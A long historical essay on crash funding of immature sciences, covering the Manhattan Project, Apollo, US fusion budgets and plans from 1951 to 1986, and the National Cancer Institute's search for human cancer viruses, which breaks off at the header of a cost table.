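# Crash funding of immature sciences: the War on Cancer, the NIH doubling and fusion

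## Crash funding and immature sciences

Crash funding is a rapid, large increase in public money for a field of research, tied to a named goal or a deadline. Since 1951 governments have tried it on nuclear fusion, cancer, missile defence and medical research as a whole. Most of these fields were immature sciences when the money came, meaning that researchers had no agreed theory from which to work out how to reach the goal. Advocates nonetheless took as models two projects that reached their goals, the Manhattan Project, which produced the atomic bomb, and the Apollo moon landings, which cancer campaigners invoked. This history is also relevant to how fast governments should now fund AI alignment, the research on making AI systems reliably do what their developers and users intend.

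### Before and after a shared theory

The best-known account of how a science matures is *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), by the historian and philosopher Thomas Kuhn. Kuhn argued that most sciences begin with rival schools that disagree about fundamentals. In the early eighteenth century, for example, there were almost as many views of electricity as important experimenters. Some thought attraction was the basic phenomenon, some gave repulsion equal standing, and others thought electricity was a fluid that ran through conductors. As long as they disagreed about what electricity was, they could not agree on which facts mattered. Almost none of the early surveys mention that chaff drawn to a rubbed glass rod bounces off again. The effect looked mechanical, so the writers left it out, and electricians only later recognised it as electrical repulsion.

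Electricians who accepted Benjamin Franklin's theory of electricity could tell which experiments were worth doing, stopped re-arguing first principles and built specialised instruments. Kuhn calls an achievement that unites a field in this way a paradigm, and he calls the work that follows puzzle-solving. A puzzle, in his sense, is sure to have a solution, and only a lack of ingenuity can keep scientists from finding it. He gave a cure for cancer as one example of a pressing problem that may not be a puzzle, nine years before Congress passed the National Cancer Act.

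Kuhn's account has a consequence for budgets, though he was not writing about them. Money for a mature field buys more people working on problems they have good reason to think are solvable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn* points out that scientists in an immature field put much of their energy into disputes with other schools. Extra money can easily pay for more of these disputes, but it need not be wasted. The Leyden jar, an early device for storing electric charge, came from experimenters who believed that electricity was a fluid and tried to bottle it, and Franklin's explanation of the jar did more than anything else to win people over to his theory. But a funding agency in 1740 would have had no sound way to pick that school over its rivals.

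Maturity comes in degrees, though Kuhn only partly supports this claim. He thought fields seldom matured suddenly or at a clear-cut moment, but he also denied that the transition lasted a field's whole history. For electricity, he dated it to between 1740 and 1780. In a 1969 postscript he conceded that immature fields have paradigms too, but held that the kind of paradigm changes as a field matures, because only a mature field's paradigms reliably identify solvable puzzles.

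When judging a funding program, it helps to ask whether the science is mature enough for the program's goal, because the same knowledge can be ample for one purpose and useless for another. In 1933, for example, physicists knew that the atom had a nucleus of protons and neutrons and that matter could in principle turn into energy. But their accelerators fired positively charged particles at positively charged nuclei, and only about one in a million hit. Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered much of this, called the hope of practical atomic power "moonshine", according to *The Manhattan Project* (Gosling 2010), the US Department of Energy's short official history. Einstein and Bohr were hardly more hopeful. A crash program for atomic energy then would probably have paid for bigger accelerators, which turned out to be the wrong tool.

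### The Manhattan Project

The missing discovery came just before Christmas 1938, when Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann in Berlin found that uranium nuclei bombarded with neutrons broke into two roughly equal pieces. Neutrons carry no charge, so the nucleus does not repel them. Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch worked out how much energy the splitting released, and Frisch named the process fission. Physicists soon found that each fission also released a few neutrons. If those split further nuclei, the resulting chain reaction could produce either controlled power or an explosion.

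Gosling traces the steps that followed. By March 1940 physicists at Columbia University and the University of Minnesota had shown that slow neutrons split the rare isotope uranium-235, which makes up about one part in 140 of natural uranium. A bomb needed fission by fast neutrons, but nobody had separated enough uranium-235 to test whether fast neutrons would split it. In early 1941 Glenn Seaborg identified plutonium, a new element that a reactor could make from ordinary uranium, and by May he had found that it was 1.7 times as likely to fission as uranium-235. That July a British group, the MAUD Committee, estimated that fast neutrons would make ten kilograms of uranium-235 explode and that a bomb could be ready in about two years. On December 2, 1942, in a racket court at the University of Chicago, Enrico Fermi's stack of graphite and uranium sustained the first chain reaction, producing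 half a watt. Roosevelt approved full-scale plants before the end of the month. The first test, of a plutonium bomb, was in New Mexico in July 1945.

It is common to describe all this as engineering. Fabius Maximus' *Could a new “Manhattan Project” produce radically new energy sources?* (2010), a blog post, puts the bomb and Apollo together as narrow engineering projects whose underlying science was already well developed. That is a fair description of Apollo, but for the bomb it leaves out most of 1942:

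- Nobody knew how best to make the explosive. Four methods were in competition: three ways of separating uranium-235 and the plutonium reactor. In May the scientists in charge could not pick a front-runner, so they recommended pushing all four at once. One of the separation methods, gaseous diffusion, required a corrosion-resistant membrane with millions of submicroscopic holes per square inch, and it was doubtful that a reliable one would be ready in quantity before the war ended.
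- Nobody knew how much explosive a bomb would take. A review in November 1941 gave a range of two to 100 kilograms, and the following summer theorists at Berkeley concluded that the requirement was about twice the estimate of six months before.
- Nobody had seen a chain reaction. The chemical company DuPont, which the Army wanted as builder of the plutonium plant, pointed this out, and thought that mass production of plutonium by 1945 was possible but unlikely. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, told DuPont to begin design and construction on December 1, one day before Fermi's experiment succeeded.

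The physics was young and much of it was untested, but the physicists had a theory that turned the goal into specific questions with answers they would all accept. They could test whether the reactor multiplied neutrons and whether a separation plant delivered uranium-235. Groves could therefore pay for several routes in parallel and drop the unsuccessful ones, as he did with the centrifuge in November 1942 after its parts kept failing.

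Large sums for the atomic bomb also came only after the MAUD report and an American review had made it look feasible. The government's first outlay on uranium research, in February 1940, was $6,000. By the time the large sums came, some forecasts of the date were quite good. A committee of the National Academy of Sciences reported in May 1941 that no bomb was possible before 1945. Vannevar Bush, the President's chief science administrator, told Roosevelt in December 1942 that bombs might be ready in the first half of 1945. More hopeful forecasts, including an earlier one from Bush, had named 1943 or 1944. The cost forecasts were much worse. The original estimate was about $148 million, and the final bill was $2.2 billion.

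### Apollo and the comparison with energy research

Apollo relied on a much more mature science. A flight to the Moon depends on Newton's laws of motion and gravitation, and by 1961, when Congress decided to pay for the program, scientists had been applying those laws to the Moon for more than two centuries. Kuhn recounts that they failed for decades to derive the Moon's observed motion from the laws, and some proposed amending the law of gravitation, until one of them found out how to apply it correctly in 1750. After that, the theory of the Moon's path was not in serious doubt. NASA still had to learn how people could work on the lunar surface, which was one of the program's official aims, and build machines on a scale that no one had attempted, but it did not have to wait for a scientific discovery.

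The budget had the same character. Stine's Congressional Research Service report, *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (2009), puts Apollo's cost at $19.4 billion, unadjusted for inflation, including about $12.3 billion for the Saturn V rockets and the spacecraft. Another NASA account gives a total of $25.4 billion without a breakdown. Apollo 11 landed in July 1969, and five more landings followed by December 1972.

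Stine compared the two projects with a different kind of program, the energy research that the United States expanded after the 1973 Arab oil embargo. President Carter called the energy effort the "moral equivalent of war", and for a few years its funding was large enough to fit that description. The amounts below are in 2008 dollars.

| | Manhattan Project, 1942–46 | Apollo, 1960–73 | Federal energy research at its peak, 1975–80 |
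|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | $22 billion | $98 billion | $40 billion |
| Average per year | $4 billion | $7 billion | $7 billion |
| Share of federal spending in the peak year | 1.0% | 2.2% | 0.5% |
| Share of GDP in the peak year | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.1% |

The Manhattan Project and Apollo took equal shares of the economy at their peaks. The Manhattan Project's share of federal spending was smaller only because the wartime budget was so large. Energy research at its height received as much per year, on average, as Apollo, yet most observers rate it the least successful of the three. Its peak lasted only six years, against Apollo's fourteen, and it took a smaller share of a larger economy, so one could still argue that the country never tried hard enough.

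Stine gives more weight to other differences. The Manhattan Project and Apollo each had one goal that anyone could check. Energy research had at least three, which sometimes conflicted: diverse sources, commercial viability and environmental protection. The government was also the only customer for a bomb or a moon rocket, whereas a new energy technology has to sell. Live Science's *Can Energy Innovation Learn From the Manhattan and Apollo Projects?* reports the same argument from American and British researchers, who wrote in *Research Policy* in 2010 that neither project had depended on firms and individuals adopting a wide range of technologies. These are good reasons to doubt the analogy for energy, but they do not cover every case, because a field can have one clear goal and one customer and still lack the theory needed to reach that goal.

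In all three programs, a steep rise in funding gave way to a steep fall.

### Grants, contracts and milestone payments

A government that has decided to spend must still choose how to pay, and the choice settles who loses if the work fails.

A grant is money for research that the scientist proposes and directs, usually after other scientists have reviewed the proposal. The scientist keeps the money whether or not the idea works out, so the public carries nearly all the financial risk. Scientists do risk their reputations and their next grants, which can make applicants cautious. Grants suit a field in which nobody at the funding agency knows what research to order. They are weak in a crash program because scientists don't have to work on the program's goal.

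Under a research contract, the agency specifies and supervises the work. K-25 History Center's *The Manhattan Project* describes an early example. In 1941 the government's new Office of Scientific Research and Development contracted with Columbia University to study gaseous diffusion. More than a year later, the Columbia group had not yet produced any uranium-235. The university had done what the contract asked, and any loss would have fallen on the government, which protected itself by also paying for the rival methods. A contractor is responsible for doing the specified work competently. If the specification is mistaken, the public bears the cost, and in an immature science a mistaken specification is a more likely cause of failure than incompetent work.

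A milestone payment is a fixed sum that the government pays only after someone has verified an agreed result. NASA later paid space companies this way. The company and its investors carry the risk because they spend their own money first and may not recover it, though the public can still lose money on milestones that lead nowhere. The method also excludes anyone who cannot raise money in advance. It protects taxpayers best but requires the most mature science, because both sides must write down, before the work begins, which results would count as real progress. This is easy for a rocket that has to reach orbit but much harder where people disagree about what progress would look like.

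### Four questions for any surge

Four questions make programs as unlike as a fusion laboratory and a cancer campaign comparable:

1. What did scientists know at the start?
2. Did the program reach its stated goal?
3. Which by-products came out of it, meaning useful results other than the goal?
4. What would have happened without the money?

Documents that scientists wrote at the time can usually settle what they knew, and are more reliable than what they remembered after a success. It is easy to say whether a program reached its goal when the goal was a bomb or a landing. It is hard for energy research, which has several goals, so a defender can pick whichever went best. Claims about by-products call for some suspicion, because defenders of a program that missed its goal have every reason to count them generously. Some by-products are plainly real, such as those of the Manhattan Project,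 whose plants passed to the Atomic Energy Commission and later to the Department of Energy, and whose organisation became the pattern for large American research projects after the war.

We cannot observe what would have happened to a field without the money. Comparing it with other fields is of limited help, because governments do not choose fields at random. They fund those that look promising or that frighten them, and a promising field might have advanced anyway. Other funders make the effect of government money even harder to estimate. In 1939 and 1940, private foundations paid for most of the American work on uranium, and some of them would presumably have carried on.

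The atomic bomb is a rare case with something like a comparison group, since several countries began from the same published discovery. Gosling reports that Germany was little nearer to a weapon at the end of the war than at the beginning, that Britain lacked the resources for a full program while fighting for survival, and that Japan's effort lost priority as supplies ran short. It seems safe to conclude that nobody would have had a bomb in 1945 without spending on the American scale. How much later it would have come is harder to tell, because these countries differed from the United States in far more than their research budgets, and the Soviet Union, which tested its first bomb in 1949, had known since Hiroshima that such a weapon worked.

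## Fusion research, 1951–1986

Fusion releases energy by joining light atomic nuclei, as the Sun does, whereas fission splits heavy ones. The United States has paid for fusion research since 1951, and for most of that time the goal was a power plant. The goal was clear, but physicists did not know how to stop the fuel from losing its heat. Much of the later argument over fusion budgets concerns whether more money would have produced that knowledge sooner.

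### What the fuel has to do

The easiest fusion reaction to achieve joins deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen. Deuterium is plentiful in seawater, but tritium is scarce, so a power plant would have to make its own from lithium. The reaction produces a helium nucleus with 3.5 million electronvolts of energy and a neutron with 14.1 million. The neutron escapes from the fuel, and a plant would collect its energy outside. Only the helium nucleus, with a fifth of the energy, is electrically charged, so a magnetic field can hold it in the fuel, where it helps keep the fuel hot.

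Deuterium and tritium nuclei both carry positive charge and repel each other. Fission avoids this problem because the neutron that splits the nucleus has no charge. In fusion, the nuclei have to collide fast enough to overcome the repulsion, so the fuel must be very hot. Physicists give the temperature in thousands of electronvolts (keV), and one keV is about 11.6 million degrees Celsius. A reactor needs roughly 10 keV. At that temperature the electrons separate from the nuclei and the gas becomes a plasma. The plasma must also be dense, because nuclei in a thin gas seldom meet, and it must hold its heat for long enough. Physicists measure how well it holds heat by the energy confinement time, the heat in the plasma divided by the rate at which heat leaks out.

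In 1955 J. D. Lawson, an engineer at Britain's atomic laboratory at Harwell, worked out in a secret report how much of each a useful reactor would need. Britain declassified his analysis and published it in 1957. Wurzel and Hsu (2021), in *Progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain*, go through the derivation and the later extension that includes heat leaks. A simplified version takes only a few lines. Suppose a plasma at 10 keV has *n* nuclei per cubic metre, half of them deuterium and half tritium, and ask when the helium alone can keep it hot:

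- **Heating.** Fusion reactions occur at a rate of *n*²/4 times 1.14 × 10⁻²², a measured constant for this temperature. Each leaves 3,500 keV in the plasma, so the heating is about 1.0 × 10⁻¹⁹ *n*² keV per second in each cubic metre.
- **Radiation.** The electrons radiate away about a tenth of that as X-rays, which leaves 0.9 × 10⁻¹⁹ *n*².
- **Leakage.** The plasma stores 3*nT* of heat, or 30*n* keV, and loses it at a rate of 30*n*/*τ*, where *τ* is the confinement time.

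Heating keeps up with the losses when *nτ* reaches about 3.3 × 10²⁰. At a density of 10²⁰ nuclei per cubic metre, far thinner than air, the plasma has to hold its heat for 3.3 seconds. Multiplying *nτ* by the temperature gives the triple product, here about 3.3 × 10²¹ keV-seconds per cubic metre. A plasma that reaches this point is at ignition and needs no more outside heating. Real plasmas need a somewhat higher triple product because they contain impurities and are cooler at the edge.

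The triple product is convenient but can mislead. A denser plasma can make up for a shorter confinement time, but neither higher density nor longer confinement can make up for the wrong temperature. Below 4.3 keV, a deuterium–tritium plasma radiates more energy than the helium from fusion supplies, so it cannot ignite at any density.

The other common measure is the gain, Q, which is the fusion power divided by the heating power the operators put in. Scientific breakeven is Q = 1. In the same simplified balance, a plasma at 10 keV breaks even at a triple product of about 5 × 10²⁰, roughly a sixth of what ignition requires, because outside heating supplies most of the heat. A power plant needs a much higher Q, because it loses energy in running its heaters and again in making electricity. Wurzel and Hsu think a practical magnetic plant would probably need a Q of 20 or more.

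### Sherwood, ZETA and the tokamak

The American program, known as Project Sherwood, was secret until 1958. It began with less than $1.1 million in fiscal year 1951, and its founders were optimistic. At Princeton, the astrophysicist Lyman Spitzer had invented the stellarator, a closed tube with external coils that twist the magnetic field to keep particles from drifting into the wall. He planned a sequence of machines from a tabletop Model A to a Model D, a full-scale power reactor. The plan was reasonable under the theory of the time, which assumed that particles escaped only when they collided with one another, so the leak would be slow and a machine of moderate size would be enough.

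Plasmas turned out to leak much faster than that. In another early design, the pinch, a strong current through the plasma creates a magnetic field that squeezes it into a thin column. If the column bends slightly, the field lines crowd together on the inside of the bend, where they push harder and bend it further, until the plasma hits the wall within millionths of a second. Stellarators avoided this kink but lost heat in other ways that nobody could explain well.

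Britain's ZETA, a large pinch machine at Harwell, started up in 1957 with an extra magnetic field to stiffen the plasma column. It produced neutrons, and in January 1958 the British announced that these probably came from fusion in a hot plasma. Physicists were still learning what such neutrons could mean, so the neutrons could not settle the matter as they would have in a mature field, and within months the British had to withdraw the claim. Instabilities had accelerated some of the deuterium nuclei in one direction, and these few fast nuclei produced the neutrons while the rest of the plasma stayed much cooler. Harwell had estimated the temperature at about five million degrees. Wurzel and Hsu's latest compilation of published results, *Continuing progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain* (2025), gives it as 0.09 keV, or about one million degrees.

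The breakthrough came in 1968, when Lev Artsimovich and his colleagues in Moscow reported that their T-3 machine had heated electrons to around 1 keV and held the heat for milliseconds. T-3 was a tokamak, a doughnut-shaped chamber in which external coils supply most of the magnetic field and a current through the plasma twists it. Western physicists were sceptical because the Soviet group had inferred the temperature indirectly, so Artsimovich invited a British team to check. In 1969 the team confirmed the Soviet figures by shining a laser through the plasma and measuring how far the moving electrons spread the wavelength of the scattered light, which gives the temperature directly.

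Princeton then rebuilt its Model C stellarator as a tokamak called ST. Model C had reached a triple product of 1.0 × 10¹⁴, less than ZETA had reached twelve years earlier. ST reached 6.8 × 10¹⁶ in 1971, nearly 700 times as much. Princeton made this gain in about two years, mostly by copying a better idea.

The table gives some of the other results that Wurzel and Hsu collected. The last column compares each with the ignition figure above.

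| Machine and year | Type | Ion temperature (keV) | Density (per m³) | Confinement time (s) | Triple product (keV s/m³) | Short of ignition by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZETA, 1957 | Pinch | 0.09 | 1 × 10²⁰ | 0.0001 | 9.0 × 10¹⁴ | 3.7 million |
| T-3, 1969 | Tokamak | 0.3 | 2.25 × 10¹⁹ | 0.003 | 2.0 × 10¹⁶ | 165,000 |
| PLT, 1976 | Tokamak | 1.54 | 5.2 × 10¹⁹ | 0.04 | 3.2 × 10¹⁸ | 1,000 |
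| Alcator C, 1984 | Tokamak | 1.5 | 1.5 × 10²¹ | 0.052 | 1.2 × 10²⁰ | 28 |
| TFTR, 1995 | Tokamak | 43 | 6.6 × 10¹⁹ | 0.28 | 7.9 × 10²⁰ | 4 |

Between 1957 and 1984 the best triple product rose by a factor of about 130,000. Some of the later gains are less useful than they look. Alcator C achieved its result with very high density at 1.5 keV, which is too cold for ignition. TFTR passed the simplified breakeven figure for 10 keV without breaking even, partly because its plasma was too hot. Above about 30 keV, extra temperature raises the triple product without a matching increase in gain.

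### The surge after the oil shock

When oil prices jumped in 1973, the government gained a reason to hurry fusion research, and American physicists already had a machine that worked better each time they enlarged it. Federal spending on magnetic fusion rose from about $155 million in fiscal 1976 to $451 million in fiscal 1982, though inflation accounted for a good part of the increase.

The agency in charge was the Energy Research and Development Administration (ERDA). Its *Fusion Power by Magnetic Confinement Program Plan* (1976) describes five paths the program could take, depending on its funding. The planners called these paths "logics". All but the slowest had a date for a demonstration reactor that would generate electricity and lead to commercial plants. The costs below are in 1978 dollars and run from fiscal 1978 to the year the reactor starts.

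| Path | Demonstration reactor | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| I. Level of effort research | Perhaps never | Not given |
| II. Moderately expanding | 2005 | $16.2 billion |
| III. Aggressive (the reference case) | 1998 | $15.5 billion |
| IV. Accelerated | 1993 | $14.8 billion |
| V. Maximum effective effort | About 1990 | $20.1 billion |

Among Paths II to IV, the faster paths cost less in total because running the laboratories cost hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Path IV would have finished twelve years sooner than Path II and saved nearly $2 billion in operating costs, more than it would have added in construction. Only Path V was both faster and more expensive, because ERDA would have built many more test machines in parallel.

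Four years later, the U.S. Congress adopted a schedule close to the reference one in the *Magnetic Fusion Energy Engineering Act of 1980*. The act called for an engineering device by 1990, to test reactor components around a plasma heated largely by its own fusion reactions, and for a demonstration plant at the turn of the century. The plant did not have to compete with other power sources on price. Congress also found that progress was "currently limited by the funds made available rather than technical barriers", and that the program's funding needed to rise by 25 percent in each of fiscal 1982 and 1983 and double within seven years. The Department of Energy, which had replaced ERDA, had argued against an earlier version of the bill as unrealistically ambitious, according to Physics Today's *Congress authorizes faster magnetic-fusion program* (1980).

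The act provided no money. It authorised spending only for fiscal 1981, at a level set by another law, and left the promised increases to later Congresses. Ronald Reagan took office three months after Carter signed the act and began cutting civilian energy programs. GAO's *Status of DOE's Implementation of the Magnetic Fusion Energy Engineering Act* (1983), from Congress's audit office, found that the department had dropped both the engineering device and the demonstration plant, citing its budget. The department now planned a single test reactor, intermediate between the two, and would not choose the design until after 1988.

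Some of the money went to the magnetic mirror, a rival of the tokamak. A mirror is a straight tube with strong magnets at both ends that reflect most of the escaping particles. Engineers liked it because a tube is easier to build and maintain than the tokamak's doughnut shape, but particles leak out of the ends. ERDA reported in 1976 that the latest designs for mirror reactors had a Q of only 1.0 to 1.1, and that a Q two or three times as high would make them much easier to engineer. The plan still included a large mirror experiment at about $100 million, which grew into the Mirror Fusion Test Facility (MFTF-B) at the Livermore laboratory in California. GAO found that by 1983 construction was running late and some scientists thought mirrors were at least three years behind tokamaks.

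By Wurzel and Hsu's figures, three years was a generous estimate. In 1984 TMX-U, a smaller mirror machine at Livermore, reached a triple product of 3.0 × 10¹⁴. Alcator C reached 400,000 times that value in the same year, and ZETA had reached three times TMX-U's value in 1957. The government had committed to a very large mirror before the smaller ones were close to working. Groves had also funded several routes at once, but he had reliable tests for deciding which to drop.

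### Was fusion ever crash-funded?

Supporters of fusion have long argued that the United States never paid for the reactor it planned, so the lack of a reactor is not evidence against the science. The spending figures mostly support them. Here are the two slower ERDA paths that led to a reactor, the funding levels that GAO calculated from the 1980 act, and what Congress provided.

| Fiscal year | Path II (2005), 1978 dollars | Path III (1998), 1978 dollars | 1980 act | Actual budget, current dollars |
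|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1981 | $386 million | $650 million | $394 million (base year) | $394 million |
| 1982 | $403 million | $755 million | $493 million | $451 million |
| 1983 | $389 million | $715 million | $616 million | $466 million |

The actual budgets look slightly higher than Path II only because they are in current dollars, while the Path II figures are in 1978 dollars. American prices rose by more than a third between 1978 and 1982, so the $451 million of fiscal 1982 was worth only about $330 million in 1978 dollars, well short of Path II and less than half of Path III. Congress also set too low a budget in the act. It wanted the demonstration plant at about the Path III date, but its $616 million for 1983, even before correcting for inflation, was below the $715 million that ERDA had said Path III would need.

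So the United States never carried out a crash program to build a fusion reactor. Spending rose rapidly during the 1970s and a plan for a crash program followed, but later budgets were too small for the plan. The shortfall also narrowed the range of approaches explored. ERDA had wanted about six small tests of other confinement ideas by the early 1980s, followed by larger versions of the best. GAO reported that work on such alternatives, and on materials that could survive in a reactor, was going more slowly than the act intended.

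Full funding would not necessarily have produced a reactor in 1998. The main reason for doubt is in the 1976 plan itself, which was more cautious than many later citations of it. The 1998 date assumed that the physics went reasonably well. ERDA intended to rate the tokamak results in 1979 as good, fair or poor before choosing the next machine. If the planners then decided to wait for better information, the reactor would slip to about 2004, even with Path III money. If the results were poor, the plan named no next machine and called for a reassessment in 1982. ERDA also wrote that it could not determine, in general, whether a faster path was riskier or safer than a slower one.

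The planners had good reason to be cautious, because they were extrapolating a long way. The tokamaks of 1976 had ions at 0.5 to 1.5 keV, and a reactor needed about 10 keV. The new Princeton Large Torus (PLT) had a plasma radius of about half a metre and carried a current of about one million amperes, while a reactor would need a radius of two to four metres and a current of ten million amperes. By then theorists could explain the violent instabilities that had wrecked the early machines, but they could not calculate the slower leakage of heat that sets the confinement time, so they estimated it from trends in existing machines. Their incomplete theory predicted that the leakage would change significantly once electrons passed 1 to 2 keV, the range the next experiments were about to enter.

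Later discoveries supported this caution. When physicists began heating tokamaks with powerful particle beams in the early 1980s, they found that the extra heating shortened the confinement time, which undid part of the benefit. Then in 1982 a German group working on a tokamak called ASDEX unexpectedly found a state in which the plasma held its heat about twice as long. Designers have relied on it ever since. Nobody could have scheduled either discovery in 1976. More money would probably have brought both the setback and the improvement sooner, because larger machines with stronger heating would have run earlier.

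The Tokamak Fusion Test Reactor (TFTR) at Princeton is the nearest thing to a direct test, because the government did build it. ERDA had planned to finish it in mid-1981 for $228 million. It produced its first plasma in December 1982, and GAO put the cost at $314 million. In 1983 the Department of Energy hoped it would show breakeven in 1986. It ran into the 1990s and holds the tokamak record for triple product, but it never broke even, and neither has any other magnetic machine in Wurzel and Hsu's compilation. The first controlled fusion experiment of any kind to pass Q = 1 was a laser shot in 2022. One machine can't show what all of Path III would have achieved. But TFTR was funded and still missed the most important physics result expected of it, which is hard to reconcile with Congress's finding that funds were the only limit.

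Both sides are probably right, but about different dates. With Path III funding, the United States could well have had an engineering test machine running in the 1990s, and would have known by then how large and expensive a working reactor had to be. A demonstration plant by 1998 would also have required favourable results from several successive experiments that nobody had yet done.

The timing of the progress also weakens the case that money mattered most. The best tokamak result improved about 160-fold between T-3 in 1969 and PLT in 1976, before the largest budgets, and another 37-fold by 1984, during the years of highest spending. The comparison is unfair to the later period, since early gains are usually easier and the big machines took years to build. Still, it suggests that the tokamak idea contributed more than any single budget increase, and a program office cannot commission such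 an idea in advance.

US fusion funding did help build a scientific discipline. Wurzel and Hsu credit the effort to make and control fusion plasmas with driving the growth of plasma physics. According to GAO's *Fusion Energy* (2025), in fiscal 1996, after further cuts, Congress told the program to concentrate on that science and on basic fusion technology instead of a power plant. Energy Department officials told GAO that they were still spending little on commercialisation, largely because the technology was immature.

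## The search for human cancer viruses, 1958–1980

In 1958, Congress first set money aside to search for viruses that cause human cancer. The National Cancer Institute (NCI), the federal agency in charge, hoped to isolate such viruses and prevent the cancers with vaccines. But scientists had not accepted any virus as a cause of human cancer, and they still had not in 1964, when the search became a crash program. Robin Scheffler, a historian at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), told The Cancer Letter, a newsletter on cancer policy, that this was like "building a rocket for a planet people couldn't agree was even out there". Cancer virologists did not know whether there was anything to find, whereas fusion physicists knew that their reaction existed because it powers the Sun.

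### Why viruses looked promising

In 1909 Peyton Rous, a pathologist at the Rockefeller Institute in New York, obtained a hen with a tumour. He ground up the tumour, passed it through filters fine enough to hold back bacteria, and injected the liquid into healthy chickens, which developed the same tumour. In 1911 he suggested that a virus was responsible.

Few cancer researchers followed this up. Doctors knew from experience that people did not catch cancer from one another, and nobody could see a virus until electron microscopes came into use around 1940. Carl Baker, who directed the NCI from 1969 to 1972, recounts in *An Administrative History of the National Cancer Institute's Viruses and Cancer Programs* that a few scientists found tumour viruses in rabbits, mice and frogs during the 1930s, but the committee that advised the new institute on its research in 1938 did not consider viruses.

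Opinion changed in 1953, when other laboratories confirmed that Ludwik Gross could give mice leukemia by injecting them with a filtered extract from leukemic mice. Within four years researchers had found several more mouse leukemia viruses, as well as polyoma, a mouse virus that caused 23 kinds of tumour in hamsters. Baker compares this change to one of Kuhn's paradigm shifts. The comparison works for mice, where virologists now had a method that reliably produced results, but they did not yet know whether the same method would work for people.

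The polio vaccine made a viral cause of human cancer an attractive guess. Jonas Salk's vaccine had come into use in 1955, after John Enders and his colleagues learned to grow the poliovirus in cultured cells. Salk, Enders and Salk's rival Albert Sabin were among the experts who met in September 1958 to discuss how to expand cancer virus research. Polio had shown that researchers could prevent a disease without understanding in detail how the virus did its damage. But polio researchers had known since 1908 that a virus caused the disease, while in 1958 no virus was known to cause cancer in humans.

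### From grants to a crash program

The extra $1 million that Congress provided in 1958 funded research and training grants. Recipients soon had trouble with their cell lines, because laboratories had mislabelled some and let bacteria or stray viruses into others. In 1963 a contractor tested 102 samples from 16 laboratories and found that one in four was contaminated. Two-thirds of the laboratories had sent at least one contaminated sample. This was a serious problem in a search for unknown viruses, since any virus the researchers found might have been a laboratory contaminant.

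Kenneth Endicott, who became director in 1960, thought that grants to individual scientists would not solve problems that needed many disciplines at once. In 1962 he set up a Human Cancer Virus Task Force and told its members to expect to finish within three to five years. In a memorandum for their first meeting, Baker asked why so much earlier work had produced so little. Frank Horsfall of the Sloan-Kettering Institute warned the others against suggesting that there was a systematic way to discover the unknown. In February 1963 the chairman, Ray Bryan, wrote that if a few years of substantial effort failed to turn up a leukemia virus, this would not prove that none existed, but the NCI should then reconsider its reliance on the animal models.

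Seventeen months later Endicott asked for $10 million more, outside the normal budget process. His memorandum listed the evidence, and it is worth looking at, because it shows how much a field can have to report before it knows anything for certain:

- Electron microscopists had examined blood plasma from just over 50 children with acute leukemia and found particles resembling mouse leukemia virus in eight. They found none in 86 healthy people. A result this lopsided would come up by chance only about once in 4,000 such comparisons, so the difference was probably real. But it did not show what the particles were. Blood from a sick child might contain debris from dying cells, or a virus that had arrived after the disease.
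- Several children had developed leukemia close together in Niles, Illinois, and in Green Bay, Wisconsin. Some of their healthy relatives had the particles too. Three other patients had fallen ill within months of being bitten by a dog.
- In London, Anthony Epstein had grown cells from Burkitt lymphoma, a cancer of African children, and they kept producing a virus. Antibodies against a mouse leukemia virus reacted with the cells, which suggested that the two viruses were related.
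- Monkeys that Epstein had injected with lymphoma cells developed bone disease. So, it turned out, did several monkeys that he had not injected.

Epstein's virus, now called the Epstein–Barr virus, was the first human cancer virus to be found. But it is a herpesvirus and is not closely related to the mouse leukemia viruses, so the antibody reaction had been misleading. Nobody could have told from the memorandum which of its leads was the good one.

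But in the same month Robert Miller, the NCI's head of epidemiology and a member of the task force, wrote in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that studies of patients had found no convincing sign of leukemia spreading like a virus. Baker concedes that the planners paid too little attention to this evidence. Congress provided the $10 million, and the Special Virus Leukemia Program began that autumn. The NCI had proposed to spend $3.8 million to produce cells, viruses and antibodies, and only $1 million on epidemiology and related field work.

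### The Convergence Technique

Endicott gave the planning to Baker, to Louis Carrese, a specialist in planning, and to the virologist Frank Rauscher. They shut themselves away for three weeks in September 1964 and adapted methods that the Navy had used for the Polaris missile and that builders used for large construction projects. They called the result the Convergence Technique. It went roughly like this:

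1. They stated a goal, which was a vaccine or some other way to prevent human leukemia. They also stated the assumption behind it, that at least one virus was indispensable to at least one kind of human leukemia and remained in the patient's body.
2. They divided the work into four phases. Scientists would find a virus and get it to multiply in the laboratory, produce it in bulk, prove that it caused leukemia while developing a vaccine, and finally run field trials.
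3. They drew the projects as a network, with arrows to show which ones needed results or materials from others. One line ran from the search for a cause to prevention, and a parallel line covered the manufacture and quality control of viruses and vaccines.
4. They marked decision points on the network. For each they wrote down the criteria for going further and the information that managers would need to judge them.
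5. They divided the network among eight working groups under NCI scientists, who proposed contracts and ranked them. The first list came to more than $13 million, and the groups cut it to the $7 million available for new contracts.
6. The heads of the groups were to meet the planners at least every three months, so that everyone could see how a change in one project affected the rest.

The planners used contracts instead of grants because one project often depended on what another delivered.

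Almost all the scientific uncertainty was in the first phase. If someone had found a leukemia virus, the later phases would have resembled the work on polio, and the network would have been a good way to organise them. Until someone did, much of the network described work that nobody could start. Baker and Carrese knew they could not estimate times and costs as precisely as a missile program could. They seem to have been less prepared for the assumption itself to be wrong. Baker mentions a second device, the monitoring point, at which managers had to decide whether to change the structure of the whole program, but the planners added it later, when they applied the technique to cancer drugs. Bryan's advice to reconsider after a few years apparently had no fixed place in the virus plan.

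The central supply of materials was useful whether or not the assumption was true. Under contract, companies and laboratories bred germ-free mice, maintained tested cell lines and made standard antibodies. Engineers at Oak Ridge, which had been part of the Manhattan Project, built centrifuges to purify viruses. Most virologists had doubted that commercial firms could make good enough material in large amounts. The NCI told the virologists to test the products by their own methods and reject whatever failed. Many of these materials later became ordinary commercial goods.

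### What the program cost

The NCI widened the program to other cancers later in the 1960s and renamed it the Special Virus Cancer Program. By 1973 it was called the Virus Cancer Program. The amounts below show how far spending rose, but they come from different counts and do not all cover the same work. They are not adjusted for inflation.

| Year | Amount | What it paid for |
|---|---|---|
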